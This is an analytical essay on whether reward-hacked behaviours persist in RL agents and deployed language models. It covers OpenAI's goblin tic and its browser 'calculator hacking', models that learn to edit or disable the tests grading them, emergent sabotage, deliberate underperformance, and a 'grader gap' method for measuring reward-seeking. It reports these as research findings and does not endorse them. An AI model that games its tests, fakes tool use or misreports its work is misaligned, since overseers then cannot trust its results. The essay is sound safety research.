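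An agent that values a subgoal terminally should give up other things to get it. On a board without monsters, researchers could place an apple and a shield at various distances from the agent. If it valued a shield at half an apple, it should choose the shield only when the shield was sufficiently closer, and make similar trade-offs across many arrangements. Researchers could also watch what the agent does after it reaches the limit of ten shields. An agent that wanted to have shields would gain nothing from approaching an eleventh, but one with a habit of approaching shields would probably keep going.

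Evidence from inside the network could also help. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) defines a goal as something a system commits to before acting, can reach by different means, and keeps active while carrying it out. An internal signal for one particular key would be evidence of a represented goal if it appeared before the agent moved and persisted through an unfamiliar detour. It still wouldn't show that the agent values the key for its own sake, because an agent can represent a key as a means to a chest. The case would be stronger if the signal persisted while the network also represented that no chests were left.

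The agent may also have failed to notice that the situation had changed. In the monster game and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the agent's input included the whole board, but a network can receive information without having learned to use it. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have discovered the mistake, but its training had never included a partner that was wrong.

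Agents often do badly when a game becomes easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on simplified Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars had stopped and a climbing game without enemies. Every type of agent scored significantly lower overall on the simplified games, whereas people adapt to such changes easily. In Pong, they trace the problem to a shortcut the agents had learned, judging the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball.

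A board without monsters is a similar simplification, so the agent could have collected some of the shields because the unfamiliar situation confused it. But confusion alone doesn't explain why it collected too many. An agent that had broken down completely should pick up shields at about the same rate as one acting at random, and this one picked up more.

Researchers could test whether the agent failed to notice that the monsters were gone by comparing the network's internal activity on boards with and without monsters. If the activity were the same, the agent could hardly have responded to the change. If it differed and the agent still collected shields, it would be more likely that the agent collects them out of habit or values them for their own sake, although the network might still have failed to connect the missing monsters with shields being useless.

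An agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment would allow a cleaner test. Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions should reduce failures caused by incompetence but could make failures worse if the agent plans towards the wrong goal. If a planner collects too many keys because it wrongly predicts that each one will open another chest, correcting that prediction should stop it. But if it values the keys themselves, better predictions would help it collect them faster.

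### Looking for a goal inside the agent

Even a network that estimates value explicitly may not act on its estimates. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. Someone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall or return to it, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

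A preliminary study looked more systematically for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with only about 5 million weights. It had no built-in planner and had trained for a billion steps. The researcher wanted to know whether it contained a general planning ability that could be redirected to a different goal.

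The first method was to train simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the agent's current goal from its internal activity. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's state, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible step obvious. Their accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent represented a goal in addition to what it saw. Adding the patterns the probes had found to the agent's internal activity also didn't make it pursue other goals.

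The second method worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on different rewards, such as hunting cows or gathering coal, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to perform the new task as well as the specially trained copy. Each task needed its own set of weights, and the researcher found no sign of a shared planner that could take any goal as its target. The researcher interprets this to mean that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, which a small change could strengthen or weaken, but no long-range planning that could be redirected.

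An agent like this could easily look as if it valued coal, because it would walk to coal from different directions and mine it. A reflex strong enough to override its other reflexes could keep it mining after it had more coal than it needed. Goal-like behaviour therefore need not come from a represented goal. But linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and the researcher considered the weight transplant results inconclusive. The researcher also never made a formerly useful subgoal useless and did not observe any persistence, so reflexes are only a possible mechanism for it.

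Studies of other small agents have had different results. Researchers found a form of long-range planning in one agent that, like the Craftax agent, had no built-in planner. In a maze-solving agent, other researchers found an internal representation of a feature that only partly matched the true goal, and altering that representation changed the agent's behaviour.

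## Rewarded quirks that reached deployed language models

Agents in mazes are easy to test because researchers can build a maze in which the subgoal is useless. The evidence from released language models is messier but on a much larger scale. OpenAI has described two cases in which a training reward encouraged behaviour its designers didn't want, and that behaviour then appeared in conversations where nobody was rewarding it. In one case ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and in the other it used a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web.

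Both cases look like retention at first, but to tell whether they are, we need to know when the reward was applied, what OpenAI removed and what the models did afterwards.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After the launch, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company wasn't especially alarmed until GPT-5.4 brought an even larger rise a few months later.

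This time most of the goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It added a prompt that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, a per-response rate about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt alone could explain some of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures. A goblin metaphor loosely resembles a subgoal, in that it was a means of sounding playful, it earned extra reward, and it is no use to someone who never asked for playfulness.

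OpenAI applied this reward only to answers with the Nerdy prompt. But as training went on, creature words also became more common in answers without the prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. For example, with invented figures, if training tripled the share of Nerdy answers that mention a creature from 2 percent to 6 percent, the share of other answers that do so would rise from 0.025 percent to about 0.075 percent.

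A network could produce this pattern if its use of the word depended on two terms that add up:

log-odds of a creature word = effect of the prompt + general tendency to use the word

Training could earn more of the Nerdy reward by increasing either term. Increasing the general tendency multiplies the odds by the same factor under every prompt, which roughly matches what OpenAI saw. Increasing only the effect of the Nerdy prompt would have left answers without that prompt unchanged. The Nerdy reward did not prevent the general increase, because it never scored those answers.

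### What OpenAI removed

The quirk spread to other answers while the Nerdy reward was still in force, so this isn't retention. OpenAI made several changes afterwards, but none of them was a test of retention.

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is not evidence that the habit was fading, because retiring a personality removes a prompt and doesn't require any change to the weights. If the answers that would have been Nerdy had become like all the others, goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66 percent without the model unlearning anything.

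OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality after release, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.5 isn't good evidence of retention, because OpenAI doesn't report that the model lost the reward and then kept the habit through further training. The timing suggests that the reward may have been present for at least part of the training. The model's training examples also contained many goblins and gremlins, which it could have learned to imitate without any reward. OpenAI doesn't report on a similar model that never received the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how many goblins to expect without it.

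OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them back. The instruction does not change the model's weights or the tendency stored in them, so a low count of goblins in Codex could simply mean that the instruction works.

### How a habit passes from one model to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread a habit from one model to others. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this makes the tic more common still. OpenAI's investigation also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

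A simple calculation shows when such a loop can sustain itself. Let g be the share of one model's answers that contain the tic. Suppose a fraction m of the next model's examples come from those answers and the rest contain no tics. Suppose also that the way developers select the reused answers multiplies the share with the tic by s. If the next model uses the tic as often as its examples do, its share is

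g′ = m × s × g

If half the examples are reused and selection leaves the tic's share unchanged (m = 0.5 and s = 1), a tic found in 1 percent of answers falls to 0.5 percent in the next model and 0.25 percent in the one after. If selection triples its share (s = 3), the tic grows to 1.5 percent and then 2.25 percent. So copying can preserve a tic for a few generations of models, but the tic grows only if something keeps favouring it, as the Nerdy reward did. Filtering the examples brings s close to zero.

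### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 also introduced a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues define it as using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though the model had performed a search. In a December 2025 OpenAI post, three of the same researchers traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

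Under such a reward, a model that opens the browser to add two numbers can earn credit for using the web without looking anything up. The designers presumably wanted real searches, so this was gaming during training, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it a form of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 kept opening the browser in users' conversations, where it received no reward for doing so. The release was in effect a very large run with the model's weights frozen, so this reveals little about the reason for the behaviour.

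The figures for later models are more puzzling. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its study of these models, presumably above the 322 in every 100,000 answers in which GPT-5.4 made up facts. The rate of calculator hacking fell to 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because Williams and colleagues drew on about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

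Frozen weights alone can't explain these figures, because each model has different weights. The steep fall after GPT-5.1 is consistent with developers having fixed the bug. If they did, the behaviour may have survived because they built the later models on earlier weights or reused earlier models' answers as examples. Alternatively, the fix may have been incomplete, or another reward may have favoured the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues don't report what the later models were rewarded for, so we can't choose between these explanations.

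OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and notes that GPT-5.1 had shown it. This is probably the same behaviour under another name. The name suggests that arithmetic had a further advantage, since a sum needs no sources. If later training penalised bad citations, the model could still have benefited from calculating after the bug was gone, but this is a guess based on the name.

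The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also badly wrong. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.2, deleted the last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. This method predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, about 21 times below the actual rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings, and report that with a perfectly realistic setting no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5 times. This implies that GPT-5.4 showed the behaviour at least eight times less often in the simulator than in ordinary use, even when it was continuing conversations from its own users.

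The model had the same weights in both settings, but apparently minor differences in how it ran made the behaviour seem almost absent. Researchers who test for a leftover behaviour in a laboratory copy of a model's usual surroundings could therefore conclude that the behaviour is gone when the copy only lacks whatever triggers it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but it comes from the same kind of simulation. OpenAI had improved the simulator by then, and in a check on GPT-5.5 the typical error for misaligned behaviours was a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

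### Frozen weights, spread and copying

A rewarded behaviour can appear where nobody is rewarding it for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. The model's weights may be frozen, in which case the remedy is further training or new instructions. Training in one context may have changed what the model does in others. The original reward may then still be in force, and correcting it is the obvious first step. Finally, a new model may have learned the behaviour from examples, perhaps without ever receiving the reward. Correcting the reward would then leave those examples in place.

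All three probably contributed to the goblin mentions. GPT-5.4 kept mentioning goblins after release, the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt during training, and GPT-5.5 had examples to imitate. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributed, but controlled experiments can.

### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research, although the training had rewarded them only for passing coding tests.

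Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and known loopholes, and the prompt hinted at the loopholes. As a control, they trained other copies in a version of the environment with all the loopholes closed. If reinforcement learning on code were harmful in itself, the control copies should get worse too.

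The copies that learned to cheat ended up cheating on nearly every problem. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of misalignment, including whether a model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, into one score. The score rose as the copies learned to cheat, but it did not rise in copies that never learned to. With five training runs in each condition, this is fairly good evidence that the cheating caused the rise.

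In another group, the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. These copies also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of the copies that never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models tested.

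Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers, one of which retold the story of the CoastRunners boat. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A model's stated view of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will affect its other conduct.

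The Nerdy prompt also made the rewarded style seem appropriate, but mentions of goblins spread anyway. This doesn't contradict the result with prompts that permit cheating, because OpenAI counted the rewarded words themselves in answers without the prompt, whereas Jose and Stastny's score covers other kinds of misconduct. A model could do well on that score and still cheat at every opportunity.

Training a model in one mild fault can also increase another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, even though sycophancy was not rewarded. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. These figures alone don't show how much of each increase came from learning to exploit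 a reward rather than from further training of any kind. A patched control like Jose and Stastny's would help show this.

### Tasks where cheating earns nothing

These studies measure whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour. To test retention, researchers would check whether the model keeps cheating in the original way after cheating is no longer rewarded. The reward could end because training has ended, even though the loophole still works, or because someone has closed the loophole.

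In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with a working loophole that allowed cheating. They then measured cheating on new problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Some versions had first gone through character training, which is meant to give a model stable values, but they still cheated.

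Such problems make cheating easy to count, but they still give the model tests to pass, much as training did, so the result is closer to a frozen run than to a usefulness test.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) study what happens when a model's attempts to cheat fail during training. They gave two small language models the ability to rewrite the tests that graded their code. In about the first ten training steps, both models often tried this, but most attempts earned no reward because the models' own code failed the rewritten tests too. The models then mostly gave up cheating and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that worked.

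Whether and when the models went back to cheating depended on how much they could earn honestly. One of the two, given easier problems, kept solving them and never went back. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, both models went back sooner. So the cheating followed the reward within a few dozen steps. The early attempts at cheating declined quickly, but they had never earned much, so they are a poor guide to how fast a well-rewarded behaviour would fade.

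Wu and Tang measured their trained models' cheating when the loophole was open and their coding ability when it was closed. Researchers could test for retention by counting how often such a model still tries to rewrite the tests when it can see that it has no access to them, and comparing that with how often a model trained without the loophole tries.

### Cheating copied from another model

Copying requires surprisingly few examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. A program checked each solution, but the models could also alter the puzzle or the program. Training rewarded them for passing the check, and the researchers separately recorded whether they had really solved the puzzle.

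When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples (about 1.2 percent) were cheats.

After this imitation the models still hardly ever cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, some adopted cheating within 100 steps, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters eventually cheated more than 96 percent of the time. A Llama model of similar size never adopted it, so the examples don't affect every model the same way. In terms of the loop equation, the models picked up a very slight habit of cheating through imitation, and the reward then selected it.

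A further experiment suggests that the cheats in the examples were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. In all three small models they tested, cheating started later with 5 percent cheats than with 10 or 20 percent. In two of the three, it also levelled off at a lower rate.

A model may also learn a particular method of cheating from the examples. The model with 7 billion parameters almost always disabled the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target instead. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

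The check rewarded cheating throughout this reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that copying can lead a model to start gaming, but it doesn't test whether the gaming lasts after the reward is removed. It also shows that a new model needs to inherit only a little of the habit for this to happen. The calculation above suggests that the goblin habit would have dwindled if OpenAI had removed the Nerdy reward but left a few examples that mentioned goblins. Those examples could still have been enough to bring it back if a later reward had happened to favour playful answers.

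Khalifa and colleagues filtered their examples with a common method, keeping only the solutions that passed the check. Successful cheats pass by definition, so the filter kept all of them. Creature words are much easier to remove because a text search will find them, though someone still has to decide whether to remove mentions of frogs.

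## Agents that follow what they believe is rewarded

A model that cheats on coding tests may have learned one trick, such as disabling the check, or it may have learned to work out what earns a reward and do that. Both kinds of model cheat while cheating is rewarded, but they should behave differently from each other once they believe it is no longer rewarded.

Suppose a language model steers the parcel robot and can read notices in the building. It has worked out that every pickup earns a point, so it picks up and drops the key all day. Then it reads a notice that picking up keys no longer earns points but ringing a doorbell does. If the model believes the notice, it should switch to ringing doorbells at once, even if its weights are frozen. A robot that cycled the key out of habit would keep doing so.

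The model in this example is a reward-seeker because it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It games the key bonus as thoroughly as any agent could, but once the bonus is removed, it gives up the key sooner than almost any other agent would. It keeps seeking reward and moves on to the doorbells. Strong gaming can therefore predict weak retention of a particular subgoal.

Further training may not remove this tendency. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as a model that shares the designer's aims, so training doesn't penalize it. Punishing the robot for cycling keys might teach it only that keys no longer earn reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from members of the same team, suggests that the problem is structural, because a designer can't reward a model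 for not trying to get a high reward.

It is hard to predict what a reward-seeker will do when it believes nobody is grading it, because it then has no approval to pursue.

### Cheating by rule and cheating by belief

Gaming alone doesn't show that an agent is a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the testing program to skip difficult tests. The model could have learned this as a narrow rule, without reasoning about how anyone scores its work. The CoastRunners boat also falls outside the paper's definition of a reward-seeker, since nothing suggests that it had any idea of a grader.

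A reward-seeker won't necessarily cheat. If the grader checks the work well, the easiest way to score well may be to do the task properly. Such a model could have never cheated and still start as soon as it found a gap in the checks.

A designer could tell the two kinds of cheating apart by counting skipped tests as failures and making sure the model knows. A model that cheats by following a learned rule would probably keep adding the skip marker, at least until further training discouraged it. A model that cheats because it believes the marker is rewarded would stop adding it, and might look for another way to pass. Gaming predicts weak retention only for the second model.

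### The grader gap

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, published their method for measuring reward-seeking. They train two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and another authority prefer opposite styles of code. In the second copy's documents, they swap the two preferences.

The styles are matters of taste, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. The other authority is either the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The law serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each authority.

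The measure is called the grader gap. If f is one of the styles, then

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority opposes it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and the other authority prefers it

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its answers and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users instead would have a negative gap. A model that used comprehensions 95 percent of the time out of habit, regardless of what was in the documents, would have a gap of zero.

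An early version of the experiment shows why the second authority is necessary. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it switched to comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell whom it was trying to please.

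The team then checked the method on models where they already knew the right answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

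The results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On three other sets of tasks, it still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, which named users as its priority in only 82 percent of its answers to direct questions, while the other two versions named the authorities they were trained to please in 94 and 99 percent. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four sets of tasks, so changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

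### A gap that grew during reinforcement learning

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever authority it read about.

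The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of standard programming exercises the estimated probability that there was any growth was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on the opposing authority.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the contents of the documents more often in their reasoning, which could make the gap grow even if the model's priorities hadn't changed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition, which weakens the check.

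Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish a task only by using a tool that it had just promised a supervisor not to use. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

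| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. After it read the documents about an honest grader, the rate fell to 9 percent, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A reward-seeker should behave this way, nearly giving up a frequent behaviour once it believes that the behaviour isn't rewarded.

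However, some of the drop may be unrelated to the grader. Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, and both made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often. The experiment also doesn't measure retention, because the study doesn't report whether o3's training had ever rewarded broken promises.

The coding style experiments are further from testing retention. They show how readily a model adopts a style that it believes the grader likes, but a model could adopt a new style quickly and still be slow to abandon one that months of reward had reinforced.

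### Two models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, another safety organization, supplied two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, that it had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests that graded them. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, averaging the gap for comprehensions over the three opposing authorities. The gap was 86 points in the trained gpt-oss model, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained Kimi model, compared with 2 in the original.

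The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. Learning only to edit test files should not change how a model writes lists, so the large increase suggests that the gpt-oss model had learned something more general about pleasing graders. Redwood had independently formed the impression that this model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly.

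The Kimi model may be closer to cheating by rule, but there are other explanations for its small gap. The documents described OpenAI's graders, which a model from another company might not connect with its own training. On one set of tasks, the model also rarely mentioned what the documents said in its reasoning. A small gap can mean that a model's behavior doesn't depend on what the grader rewards, or that the model didn't draw on the new belief during the task.

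The researchers also checked whether the models still cheated after training on the documents. They used coding tasks that included one impossible test, which a model could pass only by cheating. The Kimi model edited the test file in 13 percent of its attempts, while its original version never did. The gpt-oss model edited the file in 2 percent, no more than its original version. But it passed the impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original, mostly by writing code that gave the required wrong answer for that one input.

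So the model with the larger grader gap had mostly stopped using its old trick but still found ways to pass, while the model with the smaller gap kept using the trick. We would expect this pattern from the distinction between rules and beliefs, but the evidence is only suggestive, because there are only two models and the documents contained no claim that editing tests was no longer rewarded. Training on the documents may simply have overwritten part of what the gpt-oss model had learned.

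The same gpt-oss model also showed behavior more like a habit. After training on documents about a single authority, it had to answer simple questions about that authority's preferences in a chat with no tools. In 23 of 96 cases it gave no usable answer, typically because it tried to search an unavailable code repository or the web, which it also couldn't access. The versions trained to please an authority gave no usable answer in only one or two of 96 cases. Højmark and colleagues attribute the searching to the model having been trained to look for information about its grader. If they are right, a model can respond strongly to beliefs about reward and still carry out a search that can't succeed.

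### How deep the new beliefs go

All of these results depend on the documents changing what the models believe. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the information was planted, and found no clear cases. But a model can accept a belief without using it. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, models often answered direct questions about the grader correctly but didn't recall the same facts while working. The team suspects that on harder tasks the models concentrate on the work and don't think about the grader.

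Teaching a model a belief can also affect its behavior in unintended ways. In a separate experiment, the team taught Kimi K2.5 that its developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did, but the reason was that it had concluded that the erasure had already happened and that it wasn't clever enough to do well.

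Training on documents also produces a new model, and the team didn't broadly compare the new models with the originals to look for other changes. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one of the researchers said the method might stop working on more capable models, which would be better at spotting false information.

The grader gap also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as protection against changes to its weights. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes testing this by changing what the model believes about the grader's power over it. A model that sought approval only for protection should stop seeking it from a grader that it believes can no longer affect it, even if that grader still gives out points.

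### Disagreement about what reasoning about graders means

Models often mention graders in their written reasoning, but researchers disagree about how much this reveals. In a March 2026 OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 wrote more about how someone might score or monitor it as its reinforcement learning went on, but successful cheating in its training tasks stayed very rare. In one test, the model had the chance to falsify a copy of its survey answers before sending it to a safety board. It reasoned about oversight increasingly often, but misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the beginning.

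Some researchers think reasoning about the grader is often reasonable. In the discussion of *RL creates split personas*, a commenter compares this reasoning to sitting an exam, where sensible people write their solutions in the way that earns marks. One critic goes further, arguing that a model given an ambiguous task has to consider who wrote it and what that person would count as a good answer, so thinking about the grader may just be part of understanding the task.

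The grader gap avoids much of this dispute because it measures what models do when the grader's preferences differ from someone else's. This is like checking whether an exam candidate writes in the examiner's favourite style even when the school has asked for a different one. If the school likes that style too, using it does no harm.

The same critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but doubts that this explains most of their faults in everyday use. Many look more like reflexes. For example, a model may explain accurately why a user dislikes one of its verbal habits and then repeat it in the next answer, whereas a model flexibly pursuing approval would stop. The critic suggests that models may pursue reward on tasks that look like graded exercises and behave quite differently elsewhere.

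One of the study's researchers replied that models do cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding work. The two sides partly agree, since Højmark and colleagues also think a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others. The two sides disagree about how much of a released model's behaviour reward-seeking explains.

A commenter on the forum version of the study by Højmark and colleagues quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes internal signals that the model expects someone to grade its work. When Anthropic suppressed these signals, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. When it made training tasks look more like ordinary use, some of the model's coding habits changed considerably, but the signals weakened modestly at most. Some rewarded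 habits therefore seem to depend partly on the expectation of a grader and partly on other features of the situation.

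## Why evidence for one is not evidence for the other

A reader who has watched the CoastRunners boat circle through its lagoon might expect it to go on hitting targets after the points stop. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The boat kept hitting targets and never finished the race.
2. So it values hitting targets.
3. So it will keep hitting them when they no longer earn points.

The opening statement is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who skips a meal to buy a book shows that they care about the book, because they also wanted the meal. The boat made no comparable sacrifice, because circling scored more than finishing could. The designers, who had wanted a race, were the ones who lost out. Continuing to circle while on fire also looks like devotion, but the boat still scored more than it would have by finishing, even after any points lost to the fires.

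The step from circling to valuing is the weakest. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. Circling is therefore evidence about the score and the course, and much less about the boat. Turner makes the general point in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that "different motivations can produce identical behavior". Langosco and colleagues mention a related result from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. The behaviour often fits several rewards, and observing more of it cannot show which is right.

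People can also easily confuse what a reward function scores with what an agent values. Marklund and colleagues cite the boat as a case in which a reward function contains instrumental goals (means) as well as terminal ones (ends). Their claim is about the score, which gives points for targets as if they were worth having for themselves. It doesn't establish that the boat values them that way. Similarly, a salesperson on commission is paid as if sales were an end, but may not care about sales at all.

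Even if the boat did value targets, further training could change that, and a boat with frozen weights would keep circling whatever it valued.

### What circling does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer can learn from the circling. The observer gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the circling would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer who hasn't yet seen the boat thinks it equally likely to race or to circle, and divides the 50 percent for circling among three explanations.

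| Explanation | Before watching | Chance of circling while targets pay | After watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat races | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Habit | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| Terminal valuation | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| Reward-seeking | 15% | 1 | 30% |

Habit was six times as likely as terminal valuation before the observer saw the boat circle, and it still is. Another thousand laps would not change the relative odds, since all three explanations predict them equally well. Circling could favour one explanation only if that explanation predicted it more strongly than the others did, and anyone claiming this would have to give a reason.

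The probability of terminal valuation has doubled, though, from 5 to 10 percent, because the observer has ruled out a boat that races. That has also doubled the probability of reward-seeking, which predicts that the boat will leave once it learns that the points have stopped. So gaming is weak evidence for retention if the alternative is a boat that never went near a target. That is a poor comparison, because a boat that hit each target once on its way to the finish would also have earned points for targets and could have picked up the same habit without gaming.

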